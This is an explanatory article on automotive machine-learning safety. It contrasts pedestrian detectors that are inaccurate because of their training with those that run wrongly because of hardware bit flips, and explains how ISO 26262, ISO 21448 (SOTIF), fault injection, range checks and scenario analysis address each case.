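# Hazards from inaccurate trained models and hazards from faults in running them

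## What separates an inaccurate model from a faulty run of the model?

Modern cars use machine learning for safety-related work, such as finding pedestrians in camera images or predicting the path the car should follow. These functions can cause harm in two ways. The trained model may be inaccurate and give a wrong answer even on a computer that works perfectly, or the model may be sound but the computer may run it wrongly because of a hardware or software defect. The automotive industry has a separate safety standard for each problem, and engineers use different methods for each to show that a system is safe.

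### One missed pedestrian, two causes

An automatic emergency braking system might use a neural network that outputs a box around every person it detects in each camera image, and braking software that acts on the boxes. A car with this system is driving toward a low evening sun when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The network outputs no box, and the car does not brake.

Suppose first that the computer worked perfectly. The network missed the person because its developers had trained it mostly on daylight images, and it never learned to recognise people in poor light. Any other computer running the same network on the same image would also miss the person. Every car that carries this network has had the same weakness since it left the factory.

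Detectors can miss people in poor light even when the computer running them works correctly. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of person detectors for aerial search and rescue, tested one detector on 300 real images taken at dusk or at night, and the detector found 2 of the 759 people in them. Darkness explains only part of that result, because the people also differed in scale and setting from those in the training images, a mismatch known as domain shift. For road vehicles, *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes the accuracy of models that use ordinary colour cameras as highly dependent on lighting. It proposes adding labelled night-time data, which a pipeline produces automatically by finding people in infrared images and copying the labels to matching colour images.

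Now suppose that the developers did include plenty of low-sun images, and the network reliably found such pedestrians in tests. A few minutes before the accident, a cosmic ray struck a memory chip and flipped one bit in a number the network uses. The car's network no longer computed what the developers had tested. Another car with the same network and uncorrupted memory would have braked.

One bit can matter this much because of how computers store numbers. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction. Flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected such flips into three widely used object detectors. Flips in the fraction bits had no relevant effect. In the worst cases,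 a single flip elsewhere removed about 90% of the correct detections in an image or added well over a hundred false ones.

How long the damage lasts depends on the type of fault and where it occurs. Qutub and colleagues distinguish a transient fault, which they removed after one image, from a permanent one, in which a memory cell stays stuck at 0 or 1. With a single cell stuck at 1, detectors kept missing up to about 64% of the objects they would otherwise have found across a sequence of images. A fault can corrupt an intermediate result passed between layers of the network, or it can corrupt one of the stored numbers that the network learned in training, which the computer reuses for every new image.

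### What training produces, and what running a model means

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In supervised training, an algorithm works through labelled examples and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the labels. The developers then freeze the weights. The result is the *trained model*, a fixed function that assigns an output to every possible input. The developers of a pedestrian detector, for example, do not write down what a pedestrian looks like. The training data take the place of a detailed specification, as Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. This is one reason the function can be wrong for some inputs without anyone having noticed.

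Running the model, which engineers call inference, means computing that function on a new input. The computer loads the weights into memory and carries out the formula's multiplications and additions without changing the weights.

To state the difference exactly, let *f* be the function that training produced, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer for *x*, and *r* the result the computer actually delivers.

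- The model is inaccurate on *x* if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*.
- The run is faulty on *x* if *r* ≠ *f*(*x*).

The correct answer *y* appears only in the first line. When a computer runs an inaccurate model perfectly, it delivers *r* = *f*(*x*), but the pedestrian still goes undetected. The second line compares the computer's result only with the output of the model it is supposed to run, so a faulty run can still give a correct answer. Both conditions can hold at once, as when a poorly trained network is stored in damaged memory.

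Vehicles seldom use a trained model alone. Conventional software usually prepares the model's input and checks its output, for instance by discarding implausible detections. The *ML system* is the trained model together with this software. A wrong output from the model does harm only if the rest of the system lets it through.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of three terms that people mix up in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

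A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but the sequence often stops early. A fault can have no effect until some input or condition activates it. An error can do no harm because the program overwrites the corrupted value or never uses it. A failure at one level is a fault at the next level up, because a component that delivers wrong service affects whatever depends on it.

In the memory version of the accident, the particle strike is the fault and the altered number is the error. As the network calculates with that number, the error spreads from layer to layer until the detector outputs no box for a person in plain view. The missing box is a failure of the detector and a fault for the braking system, which as a result fails to slow the car.

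ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) describes the same progression for cars, starting from systematic software faults, systematic hardware faults or random hardware faults. Systematic faults come from the design or specification, so every copy of the product has them, while random faults occur in individual parts. Faults with different causes can lead to the same vehicle failure, so an observer who sees only that the car did not brake cannot tell which cause was responsible.

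The daylight-trained network is harder to place on the chain. It certainly failed. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure even when a system does exactly what its specification prescribes, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. But no part broke and no programmer made a coding mistake. Whether to call the learned weakness a "fault" is partly a matter of convention, and the automotive standards use a different word for it.

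### Functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality

The older of the two standards is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, to road vehicles. It covers *functional safety*, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context, so ISO 26262 does not require zero risk.

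This definition covers the flipped bit but not the network that never learned about low sun. The gap dates from the first edition, in which ISO (2011) expressly excluded the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, that is, how well they do their job when nothing is broken. The second edition, whose vocabulary is set out in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles, along with guidance on semiconductors, but still covered only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. A further revision is under way, and comments on a working draft to succeed the 2018 vocabulary closed in March 2026.

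Leaving out nominal performance does little harm for a device such as an airbag controller, for which manufacturers have well-established methods of design and testing. The omission is serious for a system that interprets its surroundings through cameras and radar, because such a system can behave dangerously even when no component is faulty. ISO addressed this in 2019 with a preliminary standard, ISO/PAS 21448. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022. It covers all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on monitoring vehicles after their release to users.

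ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from functional insufficiencies, either in the intended function or in its implementation. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver switching on a motorway assistant in a town. Three other terms are central to the standard.

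A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in the specification or a limit on technical performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. If the developers of the braking system never listed low sun among the conditions it had to handle, the system has an insufficiency of specification. If they listed it but the network still could not handle it, the system has a performance insufficiency.

A *triggering condition* is the specific circumstance that exposes the insufficiency. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and that road led to the mistake. For the missed pedestrian, the triggering condition is the low sun.

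The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developers have specified a driving automation system. These conditions can concern place, time, weather or the vehicle itself, such as its speed. The ODD affects how engineers classify the accident. If the ODD includes dusk, the miss is a shortcoming of the system. If it excludes dusk and the driver switched the system on anyway, ISO treats that as misuse, whether or not the car could have prevented it.

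ISO describes functional safety (ISO 26262) and safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF (ISO 21448), as complementary. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from that function. ISO 21448 assumes that engineers have dealt with hardware and software faults under ISO 26262, and examines whether the intended function is safe.

### The claim that SOTIF suits inaccurate models

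Simon Burton connected this division to machine learning in a 2022 paper. He observed that established software safety methods are designed to find errors such as division by zero or mismatched pointers. These methods still apply to the platforms on which engineers train and run a model, but they are poor at finding errors caused by unsuitable training data or a changed environment. The SOTIF approach "seems well suited for arguing the performance of the trained ML model" across the situations in its operating domain. Burton left faults in execution to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 and did not consider them in detail.

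Burton and Herd (2023) wrote in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that SOTIF appears well suited to discussing the safety of machine-learning functions whose "hazardous behaviors are caused by inaccuracies in the trained model itself", as opposed to faults in running it. They added that SOTIF therefore forms the basis of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that was then still in development.

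The 2023 wording is more precise about causes because the claim itself includes the contrast with execution faults, which limits its scope. In 2022 that contrast came several pages after the claim. The 2023 version is also broader in one respect, since it concerns the safety of the function as well as the performance of the model. Both versions are rightly hedged ("seems", "appears"), because neither paper reports an experiment in which SOTIF methods made a learned function safer than some alternative did. The claim is supported instead by a conceptual fit. SOTIF requires no explicit fault, and an inaccurate model contains none in the usual sense. SOTIF methods are used to find conditions that expose a latent weakness, and Burton and Herd can translate this directly to models. A known triggering condition is an input known to make the model go wrong, and an unknown one is an input that the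 training and test data did not cover. This fit is a good reason to borrow the framework, but it does not show how well the framework performs in practice.

Execution faults also matter for neural networks. Burton and Herd explicitly assume them away, but note that systematic and random hardware faults need an additional line of argument. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Supercombo, the network inside the production driver-assistance system OpenPilot, in a driving simulator. They flipped pairs of bits in its stored weights, because a common form of error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. Random flips caused no collisions. The researchers then searched for the most damaging bits and flipped them at dangerous moments, such as when the car was already close to the vehicle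 ahead. Of 400 simulated drives, 24.5% ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision.

Those percentages measure how bad a fault can be, not how often one occurs. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip, and cosmic radiation flips bits at random. An attacker might search for the most harmful pairs, but deliberate memory corruption is a cybersecurity issue, which ISO 21448 excludes from its scope and leaves to ISO/SAE 21434.

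ISO wrote the SOTIF standard for systems with and without machine learning. Burton and Herd trace it to safety problems with driver assistance systems. ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly, weak robustness to variations in sensor input and unexpected decisions by algorithms as typical causes of hazards. It adds that these are particularly relevant where a function uses machine learning, but all of them can occur without it. One of ISO's examples of an insufficiency of specification is an adaptive cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its developers specified the headway distance incompletely, which can happen in a system with no learned components.

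## Why do functional safety methods miss errors that a model has learned?

Most functional safety methods check whether the computer's result *r* differs from *f*(*x*), the output that the trained model defines for the input *x*, or whether a program differs from its written specification. A learned error is a difference between *f*(*x*) and the correct answer *y*. Detecting one requires *y*, which is not available to the braking system of a moving car.

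### Protection in the hardware

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each group of data bits. When the processor reads the data, the memory recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two but cannot repair them. It adds that the circuits that multiply and add in AI chips have no such protection. The weights of a network trained only on daylight images pass the memory check on every read, because the memory returns exactly the weights that training produced.

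Lockstep processors also detect errors in arithmetic. Two processors execute the same instructions on the same data, and a comparator checks their results step by step. If the results differ, at least one processor is faulty, and the system can shut the function down or hand control to the driver. With three processors, the system can use the majority result and keep running.

Running the same computation on two processors and comparing the results catches random hardware faults because they rarely affect both processors in the same way at the same moment. If each processor fails independently with probability *p* in a given run, both fail with probability *p*², which is tiny when *p* is small. Learned errors are not independent. Two identical copies of a model produce *r*₁ = *f*(*x*) and *r*₂ = *f*(*x*), so they agree whether or not *f*(*x*) is right. If the first copy misses a pedestrian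 in low sun, the second misses the same pedestrian with probability 1. The comparator finds no difference, and further copies would only add votes for the same wrong result.

Redundancy can expose a learned error if the redundant models differ. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, recommended running pedestrian recognisers built from different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. The benefit depends on how much the recognisers' mistakes differ. Two networks trained on separate collections of images can still miss the same person at dusk if both collections contain few dusk scenes.

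A watchdog timer guards against a program that hangs or runs too slowly. The program must reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it fails to, the watchdog restarts the processor or triggers a fallback. A neural network does much the same amount of arithmetic whether it detects a pedestrian or misses one, so a wrong answer arrives on time and the timer doesn't expire.

### Protection in the development process

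Duplicated hardware cannot reveal a software bug either, because both processors run the same faulty code. ISO 26262 therefore relies on a disciplined development process, which engineers draw as a V. On the left side, they refine safety requirements into a software architecture and then into code. On the right side, they test each level against the matching requirements.

Functional safety methods include coding rules. One rule forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, because that can confuse reviewers and hide a bug. These rules still help with the code that loads a network's weights and multiplies them. But that code can be flawless while the network misses pedestrians, because the network's behaviour depends on the values of the weights, which the coding rules do not cover.

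Unit tests run one component on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They can find a learned error if the tester picks an input that exposes it and knows the correct answer, but it is hard to decide when testing is sufficient. For ordinary code, engineers measure coverage, such as the share of statements or branches that the tests have executed. Each branch corresponds to a case that a programmer thought of, so an untested branch points to an untested case. But a typical detector runs the same few loops of multiplication for every image. A single daylight photograph can execute almost all of that code, so coverage will be high even if nobody has tested an image taken at dusk.

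Traceability links every hazard to a safety goal, the goal to requirements, and the requirements to code and tests. A reviewer can follow these links to check that some code addresses each hazard. For a learned detector, the links stop at the trained model. Developers can require the detector to recognise people against low sun, but they cannot point to the weights that fulfil that requirement.

### How many of the ISO 26262 methods apply to a trained model

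Salay and colleagues assessed the software part of the first edition of ISO 26262 (2011) method by method. Of the 75 software development techniques they counted, 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. They concentrated on the 34 because they assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture conventionally.

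They sorted each technique into one of three categories:

- **Directly applicable.** Most of these techniques treat the unit as a black box, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range. Fault injection also applies, since engineers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random.
- **Applicable after adaptation.** In a walk-through, for example, colleagues read through a program together, which they cannot do with a list of weights.
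- **Not applicable.** These techniques only make sense for code, like the rule about variable names.

About 40% of the unit-level techniques (roughly 14 of the 34) fell into the last category. The share was similar among the techniques that the standard recommends. ISO 26262 varies its recommendations with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strict the safety work must be. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower grades, where the risk is smaller.

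A longer report by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counts 83 methods instead of 75. The earlier count probably left out the eight coding guidelines in the 2018 list, which would explain the difference. Both counts give 34 methods at unit level.

The 2018 report also separates two obstacles. Developers have no complete specification for a learned function, and people cannot interpret the resulting model. For each obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would still apply if only that obstacle were present. They gave each recommended method one point and each highly recommended method two, then averaged the results over the four ASILs.

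| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector faces both obstacles at once, and the report does not score that case. The detector's score in each column can be no higher than the lower figure, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply.

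These figures reflect the researchers' judgement about which methods make sense for a trained model, not how many learned errors those methods would find. Fault injection, for instance, needs no change to apply to networks, but it shows how a network responds to damage, not whether the undamaged network recognises pedestrians.

### Why training examples cannot replace a specification

A conventional braking rule might require braking when the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed is less than 1.5 seconds. It defines the correct output for every distance and speed, including combinations that nobody will ever test. A reviewer can therefore compare the code with the rule and conclude that the code is correct for all of them.

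A training set is a finite list of pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *yₙ*), and it specifies the correct output only for the inputs in that list. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Nearly all of them are noise, but the ones a camera could plausibly record still far outnumber any collection of photographs. The network's output for an image outside the training set depends on its design and on the training algorithm.

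Salay and Czarnecki add that developers have no guarantee that the training examples represent the conditions on the road. Dangerous situations are often rare, so a training set can represent normal traffic accurately and still contain very few of them. Conditions may also change after training. Training does not count as verification, because the algorithm fits the model to the examples. Good results on those examples are therefore expected, and they are weak evidence of how the model will perform on other inputs.

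Developers cannot write the missing specification in full. Salay and colleagues consider the task of recognising a pedestrian. People learn such categories partly from examples and cannot reduce them to a complete set of rules, which is why developers use machine learning for the task. Developers can still write a partial specification, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Software can then discard any taller detection, which removes some false detections but does not help when the network fails to detect a person.

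They proposed relaxing the demand for a complete specification where a function needs perception, and keeping it where engineers can fully specify the function. They also proposed that the standard describe the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, a requirement for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques could replace the rule about variable names. For functions with a high ASIL, they doubted that better training data alone would ever reduce the error rate enough, and recommended fault-tolerant designs such as the differing recognisers described above.

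### What bit flips do to a network

Functional safety methods are still necessary, because hardware faults do change what networks compute. To study these faults, researchers flip bits on purpose while a model runs (fault injection) or expose the chip to a stream of neutrons that imitates cosmic radiation at a much higher intensity (beam experiments).

Most bit flips do not change the result. Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024), in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, tested 30 image classifiers, flipping one random bit in an intermediate result during each run. Between 96% and 99% of the flips did not change the predicted class.

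Detectors can fail in more ways, because a fault can add, remove or move any of the boxes in an image. Qutub and colleagues found that one random bit flip changed the count of missed or false objects in 0.4% to 1.8% of images when it was in an intermediate result, and in 1.5% to 4.2% when it was in a weight. Syed and colleagues found higher rates, about 6% to 9%, for DINO-DETR, a detector built on the newer transformer architecture. But they flipped only the sign bit and the eight exponent bits of each 32-bit number. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, as earlier experiments suggest, the rate over all 32 bits would be about 1.6% to 2.4%, similar to the rates for the older detectors.

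The exponent bits matter most because most weights in a trained network lie close to zero. For any number smaller than 2, the top exponent bit is 0, so flipping it produces an enormous value. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) reports that in three classifiers, this bit caused more than 99% of the misclassifications from single flips in weights. Intermediate results are larger and vary with the image, so other bits matter there too. For flips in these results, the top exponent bit caused 96% of the misclassifications in one classifier but only about 25% in another.

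An average accuracy score can hide or exaggerate this kind of damage. Qutub and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv3 on KITTI, a set of road images, and found that single bit flips in the weights cut its average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%. The flips affected only about 3% of the images, but the many confident false detections in those images lowered the overall score. The average precision of another detector, Faster R-CNN, barely changed, although the affected images lost between 10% and 33% of their correct detections on average. For a braking system, the number of affected images and the damage in each are more informative than the overall average.

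Lasting faults are worse for a vehicle than momentary ones, because tracking software can compensate for a single bad image. Qutub and colleagues simulated memory bits stuck at 1 while YOLOv3 processed a video sequence. They looked for false objects that persisted in at least 10 of 15 consecutive images, or about a third of a second. Roughly 3% of the faults in weights produced such an object. When the stuck bit was the top exponent bit of a weight, 96% did, and the false objects covered more than 81% of the image on average.

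*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports radiation beam tests of transformer classifiers on a small Google AI chip whose input buffers have no error protection. One minute in the beam corresponds to about 1,844 years of natural exposure, so the 266 hours of testing equal about 29 million years. (The paper gives 258 billion years, but that appears to be the figure in hours.) Radiation caused errors most often in the transformer layers, which do most of the computation. Errors were more likely to change the predicted class when they occurred in the patch embedding, the first stage, which cuts the image into small squares and encodes them. Engineers who can protect only part of a network therefore need to know where errors do harm as well as where they are frequent.

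Experiments that flip one bit at a time probably simplify what hardware faults do. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of simulated faults in a graphics processor's logic gates. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors that reached the output, and the errors followed patterns instead of occurring independently. Rahman and colleagues justify single flips by citing studies in which multiple flips corrupted outputs about as often as single flips. But Geissler and colleagues found a large difference when the faults struck separate places. With ten flips in the weights, all in sign or exponent bits, unprotected classifiers misclassified at least half of the images they had previously classified correctly.

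### What range checks and checksums recover

Harmful bit flips tend to produce very large numbers, so a simple check can catch many of them. Engineers run the fault-free network on sample images and record the smallest and largest intermediate values, or activations, in each layer. They then add a check after selected layers that sets any activation outside the recorded range to either the nearest limit or zero. In the classifier ResNet-50, for example, the recorded upper limits were between 1 and 45, while a flipped exponent bit can produce a value above 10³⁰.

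In tests by Geissler and colleagues, more than 98% of the bit flips that caused a misclassification came with values outside the recorded range. Replacing those values with zero cut the misclassification rate by a factor of more than 38 for faults in intermediate results and more than 50 for faults in weights. Setting the values to the nearest limit instead worked less well for faults in weights.

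The same checks did little for DINO-DETR. Existing methods place them after activation functions, but a transformer also passes information through large linear layers in its attention blocks, where one corrupted value can affect the whole image. When Syed and colleagues added checks to those linear layers, faulty detections from errors in intermediate results fell from about 6% to nearly zero. Those from errors in weights fell from 7.0% to 1.0% on one set of road images and from 8.6% to 2.8% on another. In a related detector, Lite-DETR, these added checks reduced average precision on KITTI from about 86% to 68%, which was worse than leaving the faults uncorrected. A mixed version, which set values to zero in some layers and limited them in others, restored the original accuracy. Engineers therefore have to test range checks on each network.

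Software can also monitor a network without correcting it. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for small devices that raises an alarm when internal values leave their trusted range. In tests on ten models with corrupted weights, each with accuracy about 50 to 74 percentage points lower than before, it raised an alarm on 88.1% of runs on average. It raised false alarms on about 1% of runs of the intact model.

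Checksums check for errors in arithmetic. A network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and if *C* = *AB*, then the sum of each row of *C* must equal the same row of *A* multiplied by the row sums of *B*. The computer calculates the sum both ways and raises an alarm if the results differ by more than rounding can explain. In *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), this method detected 83% of single flips in high exponent bits, 69% in low exponent bits and none of 200 in the lowest fraction bits. Missing the fraction flips matters little for safety because they hardly ever change a network's output, but missing the exponent flips is more serious.

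Neither checksums nor range checks detect errors that a model has learned. A checksum confirms that the computer multiplied the weights correctly, whatever the weights are. Range checks treat the behaviour of the fault-free network as normal. Geissler and colleagues confirmed that no test image triggered their range checks when the hardware worked, and that accuracy was the same with and without the checks. The checks therefore left every mistake that the classifiers had learned unchanged.

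### Which kind of error does more harm?

Rahman and colleagues compared misclassifications caused by an inaccurate model with those caused by faults in running it. They grouped object classes by how a self-driving car should react to them. Mistaking a bus for a taxi is tolerable because the car would brake for either, but mistaking a bus for an albatross is safety-critical. They then calculated what share of the misclassifications from each cause was safety-critical.

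Misclassifications caused by bit flips were 2.3 times as likely to be safety-critical as the model's own errors on one image collection, and 4.1 times as likely on ImageNet. The difference remained when the researchers changed the groups. A trained model tends to confuse things that look alike, whereas a corrupted number can change the answer to any class.

This comparison concerns the severity of a mistake once it has happened, but the models' own errors cause safety-critical mistakes more often than bit flips do. On ImageNet, the models misclassified roughly a quarter of the images with no fault present, and about 6% of those mistakes were safety-critical, or about 1.6% of all images. Bit flips changed the prediction in at most 4% of runs, and about 26% of those changes were safety-critical, or around 1% of runs. Those figures are for runs that each had a bit flip, and real flips are far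 rarer than that. The balance could differ for a more accurate network with a narrower task.

Rahman and colleagues nevertheless argue for protecting the hardware, and ISO 26262 requires it. They put the limit for the main chip of a self-driving car at 10 failures per billion hours from such faults. The limit doesn't cover the network's accuracy, so a chip can meet it even if the network it runs fails to detect pedestrians at dusk.

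### When the grade says that no safety work is needed

Engineers following ISO 26262 can also miss a learned error before they choose any method, because the ASIL determines how much safety work a function receives. To set it, they imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

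If severity and controllability are both at least 1, adding the three numbers gives the grade. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that ISO 26262 requires no safety measures beyond ordinary quality processes. An airbag that inflates without a crash is a typical ASIL D hazard, while a failure of the brake lights is typically ASIL B.

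In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that engineers too often read QM as "harmless". They examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while still supervising the car. A learned perception component helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road.

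In their scenario, the car is on an ordinary road that runs close to a motorway and resembles one. The component wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object, even though no hardware has failed. The researchers list several possible causes of the hazard, including a latent problem in what the model learned.

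Under ISO 26262, they rated the unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total is 6, so the grade is QM, and they noted that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. They then assessed the same feature under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, and again rated it S2 and C2. That assessment has no exposure rating to lower the result. Because severity and controllability were both above zero, the remaining risk had to be evaluated further.

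The QM grade in this example depends on the low exposure rating. If exposure were rated E3 instead of E2, the hazard would be ASIL A. The researchers also question how much the driver can contribute, because people who have taken their hands off the wheel may not know the exact conditions under which the feature is safe.

The researchers analyzed this case on paper and do not report that any car behaved this way. They also assumed, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk was above the acceptable level. The example shows that a learned error can still create a hazard in a component graded QM, but it does not show how often this happens.

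To reduce the risk, Abbaspour and colleagues would require the car to confirm its location with several kinds of sensor, including satellite positioning, cameras and radar. The system would also calculate its confidence that the road is suitable. If the confidence fell below 0.80, it would alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The threshold does not help if the system mistakes the side road for the motorway with high confidence, so protection in that case has to come from a sensor that is not subject to the same error.

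## How does SOTIF trace a hazard back to the trained model?

A car with working hardware can fail to brake for a pedestrian because of a problem during the development of its trained model. In 2022, Burton described how such a problem leads to a hazard by adapting the sequence of fault, error and failure to trained models. The problem leaves the trained model with a weakness, and a particular input exposes it. The model then gives a wrong output, the software around it fails to compensate, and the ML system acts unsafely.

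### From training data to a missed pedestrian

The accident in the low evening sun happens because the developers collected their training images mostly around midday, so few of them show a person with the sun behind them. Burton finds such causes in the training data or the design of the model. Developers may know too little about the conditions the model will meet, or those conditions may change after training. People may also be unable to check enough of the model's answers while it learns, a problem known as a lack of scalable oversight.

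Suppose the network learns from these images to recognise people partly by the contrast between their clothes and the background, which glare removes. This reliance on contrast is the *model insufficiency*. It is in the weights, so it is present even when the car is parked. It does no harm on a bright afternoon.

The triggering condition occurs when a pedestrian steps off the kerb with the sun low behind them. The computer runs the network correctly, but the network's output contains no box around the person. ISO (2022) calls this wrong result an *output insufficiency* when it comes from one element of a larger system.

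In this car, the post-processing only removes implausible boxes, so it cannot restore a missing one. The ML system outputs a clear road, and the car keeps its speed. Post-processing that also checked for radar echoes where the camera network detects nothing could prevent the accident. For Burton, a safety-related failure occurs only when the post-processing compensates so poorly for a wrong output that an unsafe action can follow. A miss that the radar check corrects is therefore still an error of the model, but not a safety-related failure of the ML system.

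An unsafe action does not always injure someone, because the driver may brake or the pedestrian may jump back. ISO therefore separates the car's hazardous behaviour from the circumstances in which it leads to harm. In an ISO example, one triggering condition makes a motorway assistant steer wrongly, and another makes the camera that should detect an inattentive driver fail. Harm occurs only if both conditions are present and the driver is not paying attention.

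Under ISO 21448, the camera network's weakness in low sun is a *single-point* functional insufficiency if the car relies on that network alone, because the weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the car also brakes for radar echoes, the same weakness is part of a *multiple-point* insufficiency, because the radar must also fall short for hazardous behaviour to occur. The network is identical in both cases, so engineers cannot judge how dangerous its weakness is by examining the network alone.

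Burton notes that a similar chain describes execution faults, with a hardware or software defect in place of the model insufficiency. The two chains are the same from the wrong output onwards, so a radar check can catch a person the network missed, whether the cause was a gap in its training or a flipped bit. The measures that apply earlier in the chain differ. More varied training images help with the training gap, while error-correcting memory helps with the flipped bit.

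### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

How developers can find and address a learned weakness depends partly on whether it comes from the specification or from limited performance.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example of an insufficiency of specification. An automated car approaches a place where a pedestrian could be hidden from view. The developers' description of the surroundings contains no "occluded areas", so the car cannot predict that someone might emerge from one. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. If trained models handle perception and decisions, the remedy includes requiring the training set to contain labelled occluded areas.

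More testing against the original specification would probably not have revealed this gap. Testers derive their cases from the specification, so a situation missing from it is likely to be missing from the tests too, and the model could pass them all.

If the developers listed low sun as a condition and the network still misses people in it, the network has a performance insufficiency. Tests can expose it because the developers knew to include that condition. The remedy may be a different network, a better camera or a lower speed at dusk. ISO's examples of limited technical capability are a sensor's restricted range, limited actuation and limited computing performance, so a network that finds every pedestrian but takes too long also has a performance insufficiency.

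Developers of a learned function often find it hard to tell a missing requirement from a failure to meet one, because the training data partly take the place of a specification. If the images contain no low sun, the developers may have forgotten to require it, or may have required it but collected the wrong images. They can check the written requirements to find out which happened, if those are detailed enough. Burton calls "detect a pedestrian in the road" too superficial. Developers also have to define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the network must detect one, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate.

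### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the scenario is known and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. The table below lists the four resulting areas, numbered as in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The other two columns apply the areas to a trained model.

| Area | Training and test inputs | Inputs in operation |
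|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | Tests include the scenario, and the car handles it | The car should behave as it did in the tests |
| 2. Known, hazardous | Tests include the scenario, and the car behaves dangerously | Developers must improve the system or restrict its use |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | The data do not cover the scenario | The first evidence may be an accident |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | The data do not cover the scenario, but the model copes with it | The car drives on and nobody notices |

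The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. The pedestrian scenario belongs to area 3 until somebody notices the problem with low sun. A test drive that reveals the problem moves the scenario to area 2 but doesn't make the car any safer. The scenario moves to area 1 only after the developers have changed the system and shown that it handles the scenario. Retraining produces a new function *f*, which may fail on scenes that the old one handled, so developers have to repeat the tests for area 1.

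*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes such a search for a mobile robot that learns its control policy by trial and error. AI agents write descriptions of difficult situations, and the researchers move newly found unsafe ones from area 3 to area 2. They propose training on these situations and testing the policy on them after each stage. In one situation, the robot has to reverse because something blocks its way, but it has no backward-facing laser scanner. Further training may teach the robot to reverse less often or more cautiously, but it cannot supply the missing sensor data. Developers who train on a newly found scenario also need separate examples of it for testing.

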